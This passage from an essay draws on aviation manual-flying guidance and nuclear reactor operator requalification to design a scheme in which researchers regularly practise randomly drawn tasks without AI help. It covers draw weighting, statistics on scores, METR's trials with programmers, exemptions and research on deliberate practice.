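In April 2013, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also issued a voluntary bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, which encouraged manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on scheduled flights. Airlines were to describe in their manuals the conditions in which pilots could fly manually, and agree on these with the national aviation authority. They were also to monitor flight data for deviations, so that they could weigh the benefits of manual flying against its drawbacks.

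In November 2013, the FAA issued a rule that required US airlines to train pilots in several manual manoeuvres in the simulator. The auditors put the deadline at 2019. Two of the exercises closely match the accidents of 2009. Pilots must practise recovering from a stall, including the nose-down push that the Colgan captain resisted, and flying without reliable airspeed readings, as the Air France crew had to. They must also fly a departure and an arrival by hand, practise slow flight, and recover from bounced landings and from dangerous attitudes such as a steep bank.

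In 2016, an FAA advisory committee on airline training made more specific proposals for scheduled flights. ACT ARC's *Recommendation 16-9* advised airlines to encourage manual flying beyond the first 1,000 feet of the climb and the last 1,000 feet of the approach. It said pilots should, at least periodically, manually fly the whole departure and arrival, and potentially the whole flight. The committee knew of no scientific evidence for any specific quota, such as ten hours a month, and advised against setting one unless evidence appeared, in which case the question should be reopened.

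The committee also recommended that every airline formally assess the risks of manual flying on scheduled flights. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a second safety alert, adopted most of the committee's advice, including the warning about quotas, but left out the formal assessment. The FAA instead asked crews to weigh the risks themselves, considering weather, traffic, fatigue, time of day and the condition of the aircraft. The captain decides case by case whether manual flying is appropriate.

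The fullest guidance is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular that also has no legal force of its own. It again leaves discretion to the captain and advises against untested quotas, and it restores a formal risk assessment. The FAA also asks airlines to plan how pilots will regain proficiency after short and long absences. Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest, and the FAA asks airlines to give these pilots regular time at the controls. The FAA still listed the circular as active in October 2025.

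Much of the circular concerns the difference between practising a whole task and practising only its easiest part. According to the FAA, a test of whether a pilot can fly a visual approach by hand should start during the descent. If the pilot takes over when the aircraft is already lined up with the runway, with flaps and landing gear set, the exercise checks basic control but reveals very little about planning, managing speed and height, talking to air traffic control or coping with a change of instructions. Similarly, an exercise involving a fault in the controls should continue until the pilot has landed, rather than end once the aircraft is stable. The FAA also warns that familiar exercises may not measure a pilot's underlying skill, and suggests adding unexpected ones.

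EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) revises the 2013 bulletin and is more cautious than the American circular. EASA notes that the FAA "suggests the possibility of extensive manual flight during normal operations", and calls for a careful assessment of the conditions under which pilots may practise on commercial flights. EASA doesn't consider the safety concern serious enough for a binding directive. The revision also drops the request that airlines agree on these conditions with the national authority.

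| Guidance | Binding | Manual flying on scheduled flights | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA alert, 2013 | No | Encouraged, for example when workload is low | Airline sets the policy |
| EASA bulletin, 2013 | No | Encouraged when feasible | Airline sets conditions with the national authority |
| FAA training rule, 2013 | Yes | None required; the manual exercises are in the simulator | FAA sets the exercises |
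| FAA alert, 2017 | No | Encouraged, sometimes for whole departures and arrivals | Captain, case by case |
| FAA circular, 2022 | No | As in 2017, with a formal risk assessment | Captain, case by case |
| RASG-PA advisory, 2024 | No | Encouraged within the airline's published policy | Airline sets conditions, crew assesses the flight |
| EASA bulletin, 2025 | No | Encouraged when feasible, after careful assessment | Airline sets conditions |

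Other rules affect when pilots can practise. In the United States, pilots can't use the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off unless the FAA has approved a lower height, so nearly every flight includes a little manual flying. Above 29,000 feet, where aircraft may be separated vertically by only 1,000 feet, airlines must use the autopilot to keep that separation. The Air France crew had to take over at cruising altitude. Pilots still can't ordinarily practise that on scheduled flights, so they have to learn it in a simulator.

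### Whether pilots flew by hand more often

Three years after the first alert, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had never determined whether airlines had increased opportunities for manual flying, and had no method for measuring how often pilots flew by hand. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and only two had analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot.

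Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the policy gave them little or no chance to fly by hand, even though it looked consistent with the FAA's advice to practise when workload was low.

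Simulator training varied as well. None of the nine airlines' initial programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend flying manually, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation even in the simulator. A pilot who conducted official evaluations said that most pilots being evaluated "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake. The evaluations therefore show little about how well pilots fly manually.

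The FAA accepted the auditors' recommendation to develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice, but replied that the 2013 training rule already addressed the problem. The auditors were not satisfied, because the FAA hadn't explained how it knew that the extra exercises would be enough.

More recent figures suggest that manual flying is still rare. According to RASG-PA, flight data from three large airlines showed that pilots flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight. If two pilots take turns at the controls, a short-haul pilot who works 40 flights a month would get at most about 100 minutes of manual flying, and a long-haul pilot who works six would get at most about 15. A pilot would have to be at the controls for 120 such flights to reach ten hours a month, which the FAA gives as an example of a quota to avoid.

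These figures come from only three airlines and include no earlier measurement, so they can't show whether the guidance increased manual flying. The FAA's 2022 circular still says pilots fly manually for only a small part of flight time, usually during take-off and landing. In Europe, EASA wrote in 2013 that airline policies ranged from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible. Its 2025 bulletin describes the same range in almost the same words. Either policies had not converged in twelve years, or EASA had reused the old description without checking it again.

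Pilots generally want the practice. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, surveyed 5,650 people about manual flying. According to RASG-PA's summary, the survey found that manual skills remain essential and fade without regular use, and that a significant number of pilots had experienced a decline in their own. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 70% of respondents said their airline supported manual flying within specific limits. When asked about their recent manual flying, 28% of respondents in the region said they had done it only during take-off and landing, 14% mentioned climb and descent, and 1% mentioned cruise at high altitude.

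One reason pilots hold back from flying by hand is that airlines monitor their flight data. The monitoring flags departures from normal speed, height or path, and a pilot flying by hand will usually produce more of them than an autopilot. If an airline uses the data only to catch these deviations, pilots have a good reason to leave the autopilot on. RASG-PA advises airlines to counter the fear that manual flying leads to punishment, and to accept greater variation from pilots who are practising.

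Accident data are little help in judging the policy. RASG-PA cites IATA's analysis of accidents in which pilots lost control in flight. Three such accidents killed 75 people in 2021. Manual handling errors contributed to 50% of the events analysed, as did failures to follow or cross-check procedures. But the percentages RASG-PA quotes would all fit a sample of just 14 events, and in a sample that small, one or two accidents could create or hide a trend. Handling errors were clearly still a problem eight years after the first FAA alert, but there might have been more of them without practice.

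Aircraft have meanwhile become much safer. RASG-PA presents Airbus data in which newer generations of jets have lower fatal accident rates, and credits cockpit technology for the improvement. Better engines, training and air traffic control may also have contributed. Even so, a policy to preserve manual skill has to avoid losing the safety gained from automation.

Practising manual flying on real flights adds to the crew's workload and leaves less attention for everything else, but it helps only when the automation fails or the pilot has to take over for some other reason. Suppose a pilot practises on 100 flights for every emergency that calls for manual skill. The practice reduces accidents only if it cuts the chance of a crash in that emergency by more than 100 times the risk it adds to each practice flight. None of the guidance gives a figure for either quantity, which may be why the FAA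 and EASA recommend different amounts of caution based on much the same research.

More manual flying beforehand might have prevented the crash of Asiana 214, but the pilot was still learning on that flight, with an instructor in the other seat and passengers on board. The NTSB found the instructor's supervision inadequate, and the crew tried to abandon the landing only when the aircraft was below 100 feet. Practice on scheduled flights needs a second pilot who is ready to intervene early.

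### What carries over to research

Pilots may have to take over within seconds. RASG-PA quotes a 2011 thesis in which Puentes wrote that flying skill can return to as much as 75% of proficiency after five minutes of practice, but the Air France crew had less than five minutes between losing their airspeed readings and crashing. Someone reviewing an AI system's analysis usually has days to warm up, so they can let their skills get much rustier than a pilot can.

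The reviewer gets no alarm, however. The Colgan captain felt the control column shake, and the Air France pilots knew that the autopilot had disconnected. The Asiana crash is closer to the situation in research, because the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed while the crew assumed it still was. A reviewer makes the same kind of error by trusting a programme that has silently dropped a third of a dataset.

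Practising manual flying only partly prepares pilots to monitor a flight. The auditors cite a 1994 NTSB study that found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents, and they say the FAA did too little to train or test monitoring as a separate skill. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned it. A laboratory could make the same mistake if its researchers regularly did analyses by hand but never practised checking someone else's.

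Research also has no equivalent of the physical skill of handling the controls, which pilots seem to keep best. Pilots in the 2014 simulator study had trouble keeping track of the situation and recognising failures, and those tasks are much closer to what a research reviewer does. Researchers may therefore have the same trouble, and can take little reassurance from how well the pilots handled the controls.

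A pilot who follows the flight director's guidance is flying by hand but leaves much of the thinking to a machine. Similarly, a researcher who writes every line of code after an AI system has chosen the method and outlined the steps has left much of the thinking to the AI. For research practice to count as unaided, keeping the AI out of planning and diagnosis matters more than keeping it out of typing the code.

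Aviation's experience is also a reason not to let busy people decide when to practice. Captains need that discretion because flying by hand in a storm with a tired crew could kill passengers. However, pilots can always find a reason to wait for better conditions, and at one of the audited airlines suitable conditions hardly ever occurred. Researchers could put off practice in the same way because of deadlines. But a researcher who does a task unaided at an inconvenient time will usually just finish it late, so a laboratory can allow far fewer exceptions and choose the practice tasks at random.

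Most researchers can also practise on real work more safely than pilots can, because a colleague or an AI system can check an unaided analysis before anyone relies on it, while a bad landing cannot be undone. For tasks such as operating dangerous equipment or changing a system that other people are using, a researcher should practise on a copy or a simulation.

Simulators would be the hardest part of aviation's approach to reproduce in research. An airline can use them to give every pilot the same rare failure, assess the response against an agreed standard and repeat the exercise until the pilot gets it right. Research has few such standards. A laboratory could test researchers on past analyses with known errors, but it would have to keep replacing them, because researchers who recognised a case would know the error in advance, like pilots who know which engine is about to fail.

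Laboratories can measure practice from the beginning, which the FAA did not do. It encouraged manual flying for years without knowing how much pilots did before or after its first alert, so it couldn't tell whether airlines had followed the advice, let alone whether the advice had helped. A laboratory could record each researcher's unaided hours and scores with very little effort. It would have to keep these records out of performance reviews, or researchers may avoid practice as some pilots do.

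## Choosing the tasks at random

A random draw keeps people from choosing their own practice tasks. If they chose, they might stick to work they enjoy, as Anthropic's staff tended to, or keep putting practice off until a better day, as captains can with manual flying.

Self-chosen tasks also produce misleading scores. Suppose half of a researcher's work is programming and half is statistics. Without AI, they would succeed at 95% of the programming tasks and 60% of the statistical ones, or 77.5% overall. If they pick programming for 11 of their 12 practice tasks in a year, their expected score is 92%. If their success rate on statistical tasks then falls to 30%, their overall rate drops by 15 points, but their expected practice score drops by less than three points, to about 90%, even though they haven't cheated.

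This researcher would improve faster through deliberate practice focused on statistics than through random draws, which have them spend half their time on programming they can already do. A laboratory can combine the two methods by adding sessions on the weak areas that the random tasks reveal and leaving the scores from those sessions out of the average.

### From a list of work to a drawn task

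The laboratory starts by listing the kinds of task its research involves. Records from the past year, such as code changes, analyses and reports, are a better source than memory, because people will probably forget the tasks that AI now does from start to finish. Those tasks need to be on the list because people practise them least. The list should also include checking finished work without AI, since people in the flight-simulator experiments caught more failures after they themselves had watched the gauges for ten minutes.

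Many research tasks, such as a three-month project, are too long to practise whole, so the laboratory has to cut them into pieces. Each piece should keep some of the planning, because otherwise the researcher practises only the easy part.

The next step is to sort the tasks into categories. Two tasks belong together if practising one keeps up the skill for the other, but nobody seems to have measured this for research tasks, so the sorting is guesswork. Categories that are too broad hide gaps in practice, because someone could draw "programming" five times and never debug anything. If the categories are too narrow, each gets too little practice. With 20 equally likely categories and one draw a month, a given category has a 54% chance of not coming up for a year.

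The laboratory then weights each category by its stakes (how much harm an unnoticed error could do) and by how fast the skill fades. A simple method is to rate both from 1 to 3 and multiply the ratings. A category's chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the total of the weights. The ratings below are only examples.

| Category | Stakes | Decay | Weight | Chance in each draw | Chance of no draw in 12 months |
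|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4% | 60% |
| Experimental design | 3 | 1 | 3 | 13% | 20% |
| Experiment code | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8% | 35% |
| Debugging | 2 | 2 | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| Data preparation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8% | 35% |
| Statistical analysis | 3 | 2 | 6 | 25% | 3% |
| Mathematical proof | 1 | 3 | 3 | 13% | 20% |
| Checking finished work | 3 | 1 | 3 | 13% | 20% |

Three levels are enough because there is hardly any data on how fast research skills decay, so a finer scale would only look more precise. One drawback of the weights is that literature search would probably go a whole year without practice.

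A script first draws a category, then a task in that category from the coming month's work. Drawing directly from all upcoming tasks would be simpler, but common tasks would crowd out rare ones. If 70% of a laboratory's tasks were programming, about 70% of its practice would be too.

Weighting the draw distorts the average score, since statistics could make up a quarter of the practice but only a tenth of the work. To estimate how well someone would do their whole job unaided, the laboratory should average their scores within each category, then weight those averages by each category's share of the work.

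Each researcher needs their own list, limited to things they have been able to do without AI. Researchers shouldn't run their own draws, because they could rerun a draw until they liked the result. The script should run once, after the list of upcoming tasks has closed, and log the outcome where colleagues can see it.

### How long a skill can go without practice

Independent draws leave some long gaps by chance. With eight equally likely categories and one draw a month, the probability that a given category doesn't come up for a year is

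(7/8)^12 ≈ 0.20

The probability that all eight come up within the year is only 9%, so nearly everyone would miss at least one.

A reshuffled rotation avoids this. The laboratory writes the eight categories on cards, shuffles them, and deals one a month until none are left, then shuffles again. The longest possible gap is 15 months, when a category comes first in one round and last in the next. With independent draws, 13% of gaps are longer than that. Reshuffling also reduces the share of gaps longer than a year from 20% to 9%. The average gap is eight months with either method.

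The laboratory can shorten the longest gap further, to 11 months, by splitting the cards into two fixed groups of four, shuffling each group separately, and always dealing the first group before the second. But a more orderly draw is easier to predict. Even in the simple rotation, anyone who keeps track will know the eighth category in advance. This doesn't harm the practice, because someone who revises statistics the week before is still practising statistics. However, their score will no longer measure what they could do without warning, so the laboratory should keep the exact task secret until the session.

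A laboratory can weight a rotation by giving important categories extra cards. With twelve cards, each of the eight categories gets one, and the four spare cards go to the most heavily weighted categories. Every category then comes up at least once in each twelve-month round, but the longest possible gap for a category with a single card rises to 23 months. A laboratory that mainly wants to prevent long gaps should use the plain rotation and add extra sessions for the high-stakes categories.

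### What a year of scores can show

If each task is simply a pass or a fail, a person's yearly success rate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks. With a true rate of 80% and 12 tasks, this is about 12 percentage points. Someone could easily pass 11 tasks one year and 8 the next, a fall from 92% to 67%, without having lost any skill.

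Comparing two years' scores is harder still, because both contain chance error. The last column of this table shows how far the score must fall from 80% for this comparison to have about an 80% chance of detecting the fall, at the usual 5% significance level.

| People | Tasks a year | Standard error, in points | Smallest detectable fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11.5 | 49 |
| 5 | 60 | 5.2 | 23 |
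| 10 | 120 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 25 | 300 | 2.3 | 10 |

A team of 25 has a good chance of noticing a 10-point fall in its average score. One person would need to do about 290 tasks a year, more than one every working day, to notice the same fall in their own score. Marking each task on a scale would give more information than a pass or a fail, but twelve tasks would probably still not be a sensitive test of one person.

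The team's average doesn't show who has declined. If five of the 25 people fall by 50 points and the other twenty stay level, the average falls by 10 points, the same as if everyone had fallen by 10. A fall of 50 points is large enough to show in one person's scores, so individual scores are worth checking too. However, with 25 people and a 5% significance level, chance alone will produce at least one false alarm about a decline in most two-year periods. A low individual score is therefore a reason to give that person a few more tasks before deciding anything. A fall in the team's average may also only mean that the work has got harder.

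### Reactor operators' practice and exams

US nuclear power plants already combine a fixed schedule of practice with sampled tests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators, and its *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* requires them to keep requalifying for as long as they hold a licence. Each requalification programme lasts at most two years, and the next follows promptly.

The standard programme includes 27 control operations and plant events. Operators practise 12 every year, including start-ups, leaks of reactor coolant and loss of electrical power. They practise the other 15 every two years, including control rods that won't move and failure of the nuclear instruments. Operators skip any that don't apply to their plant's design, and can use a simulator for those they don't perform at the plant. The regulation includes no reasons for the intervals.

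Operators also take an operating test every year and, according to NRC inspection guidance, a written exam every two years. The exam samples from 14 topics, with seven more for senior operators, and the operating test samples from 12 kinds of action. The samples needn't be random, but operators who don't know what will come up have to stay prepared for all of it. A laboratory could likewise rotate practice tasks so that nobody neglects a skill, and measure those skills with an unannounced sample of tasks.

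If an operator fails, the NRC can require more training and proof of its completion before the operator returns to duty. The standard programme also provides accelerated retraining for anyone whose evaluations clearly show a need. To keep their active status, operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. The research equivalent would be for a colleague to check a researcher's reviews for a while after the researcher had missed several practice sessions in a category.

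Senior operators get credit for the control operations if they direct someone else who performs them. This makes sense in a control room, where directing is part of a senior operator's job, but it would be a mistake in research. A laboratory that did the same could count supervising an AI system as practice, and its researchers could then meet the requirement without doing any tasks unaided.

The NRC has applied a similar idea to the people who write the exams. In answers to industry questions, archived in 2009, it let its regional offices share exam writing with the plants but required each office to prepare one complete exam a year "to maintain examiner proficiency". The NRC evidently thought that people who judge exams should sometimes write one themselves, which is close to the reasoning behind unaided practice. A commenter in the same document objected to letting the plants choose which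 topics to sample. According to later NRC answers, plants that write their own exams must take steps to keep them secure.

Instead of following the list of 27, a plant can use an NRC-approved programme in which it analyses the job, sets learning objectives, trains and tests people on them, and revises the training according to how they perform at work. Operator licensing may change soon. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists Part 55 among the regulations under revision. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the proposal would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives the end of March 2027 as the date for the final rule.

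The requalification rule dates from 1987, so a compulsory scheme of this kind can last. It is harder to tell how much skill the scheme preserves, because no plant runs a comparison group of operators who don't practise. A research laboratory would also find it much harder to write its own list of 27, because reactor designers know most of what can go wrong with a reactor and nobody has a similar list for research. The laboratory should also keep the administration lighter. The NRC estimates that Part 55 involves about 171,000 hours of reporting and record-keeping a year for 94 respondents, though this includes initial licensing.

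### METR's trials with programmers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, has already used random assignment on real work to measure how much AI speeds people up. In the first trial, which Fortune describes, 16 experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

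METR (2026) reports that in its earlier trial, programmers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. According to Dubach, the trial covered 246 tasks, and the programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster. The data come from February to June 2025, so the result applies to tools that programmers have long since replaced. The gap between what the programmers believed and what the trial measured is still a good reason to keep records instead of asking people how they are doing.

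METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to speed up the work. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were missing from the data.

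They were missing because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. More of them refused to join a study that would keep AI out of half their tasks. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One finished none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. A third compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

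METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the lower pay contributed to the refusals but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Holding the pay constant would have made the cause clearer.

These trials show that hundreds of ordinary tasks can be put through a random draw, and that people will keep tasks out of the draw if they control which ones are entered. METR randomised honestly, but only after the programmers had chosen which tasks to submit. The trials didn't test whether anyone lost or kept a skill.

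### One draw for practice and for measuring productivity

A laboratory that randomly picks tasks for unaided practice has most of what it needs for a trial like METR's. The other tasks, which researchers do with AI as usual, are the comparison group. If the laboratory records how long the tasks in both groups take and how good the work is, it learns how well its researchers work alone and how much AI is helping them.

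METR let programmers use AI on about half their tasks, while a practice scheme might keep it out of only one in forty. Such a lopsided split is less efficient. The variance of the comparison is proportional to

1 ÷ (N × f × (1 − f))

where N is the total number of tasks and f is the fraction done without AI. A scheme with f = 0.025 needs about ten times as many tasks as one with f = 0.5 to reach the same precision. To match METR's 800 tasks, it would need about 8,200. A team of 25 people who each do 40 tasks a month would get there in a little over eight months, with around 200 unaided tasks.

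Unaided and AI-assisted tasks have to be compared within categories, because weighted draws send more of the high-stakes work to the unaided group. Time is also hard to record. METR's programmers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and some couldn't say how long a task had taken. Quality can differ too, since some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. An assessor should therefore also score a sample of the AI-assisted tasks, preferably without knowing which tasks were done with AI.

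The laboratory should track unaided and AI-assisted times separately over several years, because Heydari's warning about tracking only the gap between them also applies here.

### Refusals and exemptions

Selective refusal biases both measurements, in opposite directions. Suppose a researcher has 100 upcoming tasks. Sixty would each take five hours by hand and four with AI, while the other forty would each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Over all 100, AI saves 71% of the time. If the researcher keeps the forty tasks that are slow by hand out of the draw, the measured saving is only 20%.

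Suppose also that the researcher would succeed unaided at 90% of the sixty and half of the forty, or 74% overall. Leaving out the forty raises the expected score to 90%, which makes the researcher look more skilled than they are and AI look less useful than it is. The researcher also gets no practice at the work for which they depend on AI most, so the scheme fails at its main purpose.

The best protection is to build the list from project records, so that nobody has to volunteer a task. Researchers may still refuse a task after it is drawn. Some exemptions are reasonable, for example when a task is urgent or would be dangerous to do by hand, or when the researcher is ill. The laboratory should write down the acceptable reasons before the first draw, and someone other than the researcher should approve each exemption. Similarly, reactor operators can't exempt themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory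 Commission grants exemptions only if it finds that they won't endanger life or property.

A researcher who is exempted from a task should get another from the same category. Otherwise, people could use exemptions to permanently avoid a category such as statistics. A laboratory can also let researchers postpone a task, as long as it stays on their list and the delay can't exceed, say, a month. NRC guidance similarly lets inspectors defer their quarterly observations of control rooms and training when a plant has little for them to see.

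The laboratory should also report every exemption next to the scores. If someone draws 12 tasks, skips two and passes nine of the other ten, their score is 90%. If they had done all 12, it would have been between 75% and 92%. With four skipped and seven of eight passed, the score is still 88%, but the range widens to between 58% and 92%, and the laboratory learns very little from the result.

To get more cooperation, METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay. It is also considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which would leave less room for choice but take the practice further from people's real work. Another option is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. METR expects this to deter even more participants, and in a practice scheme it would leave half the staff without practice.

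An employer can require people to take part but can't easily tell whether they secretly used AI. Secret use is worse for the records than open refusal, because it adds a false score instead of leaving a gap. It is therefore better to make postponement easy and give people time for the task within their normal hours than to make refusal so difficult that they pretend to comply.

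## What happens in a practice session

A session begins when a researcher receives a randomly drawn task. They write down what they expect to find, work alone for half a day, and hand in a result with notes on how they reached it. Colleagues who don't know whose work it is then score it, and one of them goes through the score with the researcher within a few days.

### What "unaided" rules out

Researchers can't use any tool that could do the thinking the session is meant to exercise, including chat assistants, coding agents, editors that complete whole functions, and AI summaries in search results. They can use documentation, papers, ordinary search results, calculators and ordinary software libraries, and can run their code as often as they like. They can't ask a colleague for help until they have handed in the work, because the colleague might supply the crucial idea or get it from an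 AI assistant.

Someone who uses a calculator to find a standard error has already thought that chance might explain the result. If the researcher instead asks a chat assistant why a score went up, the assistant will suggest chance, and the researcher only has to agree. A useful test for doubtful cases is whether the researcher decided what the tool should do. A library function that fits a regression the researcher chose passes this test, but a package that tries forty models and returns the best one fails it, at least in a session on choosing models.

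*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also cites the example of calculators, which schools adopted while still teaching arithmetic. The paper recommends that science students run experiments and reproduce known results even when a model has already predicted the outcome, so that they can later judge an AI system's surprising claims.

Banning documentation as well would make sessions harder but no more useful. *The Competence Crisis* (2026), a piece of design fiction about software engineering research, calls for "intentional friction", such as exercises that slow down people's use of tools and force them to reason explicitly. Having to remember the name of a plotting function slows people down without making them reason.

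Practice sessions exclude AI even from mechanical work such as writing plotting code, because an assistant that draws a plot may also mention that some of the data are missing, which may be what the researcher had to notice. A complete ban is also easier to follow than a partial one. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for research, recommends giving mechanical and repetitive work to AI and leaving judgement, interpretation and argument to people. A looser rule based on that division would let an assistant write the plotting code.

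The assistant could also be limited to giving hints, since the hint-giving tutor in Bastani's school experiment did no harm to exam marks. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) suggests, partly from that experiment, that how people delegate may matter as well as what they delegate. Hints might well preserve the skill, but the score would no longer measure what the researcher can do alone. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial with almost 1,000 consultants in which those with AI did better on data-science tasks than those without. A score of that kind measures the person and the tool together, so the assistant should come in after the researcher has handed in the result, when it can criticise the work without affecting the score.

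### How close a session comes to deliberate practice

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, reviewed research on what makes practice effective and then studied violinists at a Berlin music academy. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, sets out their conditions as five criteria:

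1. The task has a clear goal that the person understands.
2. The person can do the task alone.
3. They get immediate feedback that they can act on.
4. They can repeat the same or similar tasks.
5. A teacher designs the practice for them and guides it.

Ericsson calls practice that meets only the first four criteria "purposeful". *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) calls simply doing one's job "naïve practice".

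Ericsson and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary work is a poor way to improve. Mistakes at work can have serious consequences, so people stick to methods they trust. Work also offers few chances to practise any one thing. A baseball batter may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, but several hundred in a practice session of the same length.

A researcher working on a sampled task is like a batter in a game, and may encounter only one puzzling result in an afternoon. The task usually meets the first two criteria. It meets the third only if the laboratory arranges feedback, and the fourth only if similar tasks follow, which a random draw doesn't ensure. Few laboratories will provide a teacher. Without feedback and similar follow-up tasks, a session is little more than naïve practice without AI.

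Psychologists also disagree about how much deliberate practice matters. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants to estimate how much of the variance in performance, a measure of how widely people differ, is associated with how much they have practised. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the corrected figures. Practice explained 14% of the variance overall, with 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in the professions.

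The figure for professions, the category closest to research, comes from only seven results and 321 people. Macnamara and colleagues also found that practice explained 24% of the variance in predictable activities such as running, but 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. Practice explained 20% when people recalled it in interviews and 5% when someone logged it at the time, so faulty memories may have inflated some of the results.

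Ericsson and Harwell objected that the meta-analysis counted activities that aren't deliberate practice. Using only studies that met stricter criteria, they got 29%, or 61% after correcting for unreliable measurements. Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had earlier rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he used to cite as evidence for deliberate practice. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violinist study with a double-blind procedure and did not replicate its core finding, that accumulated practice differed between violinists at each level of skill.

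Most of this dispute concerns why some people become better than others. As Hambrick and colleagues point out, practice could improve everyone and still explain none of the differences between them, for example if slower learners practised more. A laboratory wants to know whether practice keeps a researcher more skilled than they would be without it, and neither side's percentages measure that. The 1% for professions is therefore a poor reason to skip practice. The weak result for unpredictable activities is more worrying, because much of research is unpredictable too.

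Even a good teacher can't help students improve at a task in which there is nothing to learn. Ericsson gives the example of Tarot reading, where motivated students of an experienced reader are very unlikely to get better at predicting their clients' futures however much they practise.

### When feedback teaches good judgement

Daniel Kahneman studied how expert intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuition works. When they set out to map their disagreements in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they found that they mostly agreed. Reliable intuition needs an environment regular enough to provide valid cues, and prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Experienced nurses can recognise dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests detect them, but experts who make long-term political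 forecasts do no better than newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus that such expertise develops only under particular conditions.

Only some research tasks meet these conditions. A programmer who fixes a crash knows within minutes whether the fix worked. Someone who approves a research direction may wait three years to see the result, and if the project fails, they may never learn whether the idea or the execution was at fault. Kahneman and Klein think professionals are normally expert in only some of their tasks. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. People can't easily tell where their own expertise stops, because they can feel just as confident beyond that point.

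People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Researchers can make a milder version of this mistake. If they look for bugs only when a result surprises them, they will find bugs only in surprising results and become more certain that the expected ones are sound. Some practice tasks should therefore contain an unsurprising result that is wrong.

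For some judgements, researchers should practise calculating rather than relying on intuition. In a 1969 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes poorly when they relied on intuition instead of calculating, although they knew the rules. A session on sample size should test whether researchers remember to calculate, which is another reason to leave them their calculators.

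### Three ways to supply feedback

Tasks with a known answer give the fastest feedback. Someone plants a fault in working code, simulates data with a known effect, or picks an established result to reproduce. The researcher learns the same day whether they were right, and can try a similar task the next week. But a researcher who knows that a task contains a fault will search until they find it, which isn't how they normally read a colleague's analysis. Some tasks should contain no faults, and researchers should lose points for reporting faults that aren't there. Tasks with known answers also take time to prepare, and they cover only faults their preparer can imagine.

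Past projects are better for practising judgements that normally take months to prove right or wrong. The researcher reads the plan and pilot results, predicts what happened, and then sees the outcome. A researcher could cover several projects in an afternoon. However, sound plans sometimes fail. If they succeed 70% of the time, a researcher who correctly backs them will appear wrong 30% of the time, so a fair score needs many cases. A laboratory's records will also contain few clear outcomes for ideas it abandoned early, and anyone who remembers a project has to skip it.

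Peers can score almost anything, including a real task to which nobody knows the answer. Hiding the author's name keeps reputation and friendship out of the score, though in a group of six the writing style may give the author away. More seriously, peers can share a blind spot and reward a convincing mistake. Averaging two scorers' marks reduces the effect of random differences between them, but it doesn't remove an error they share.

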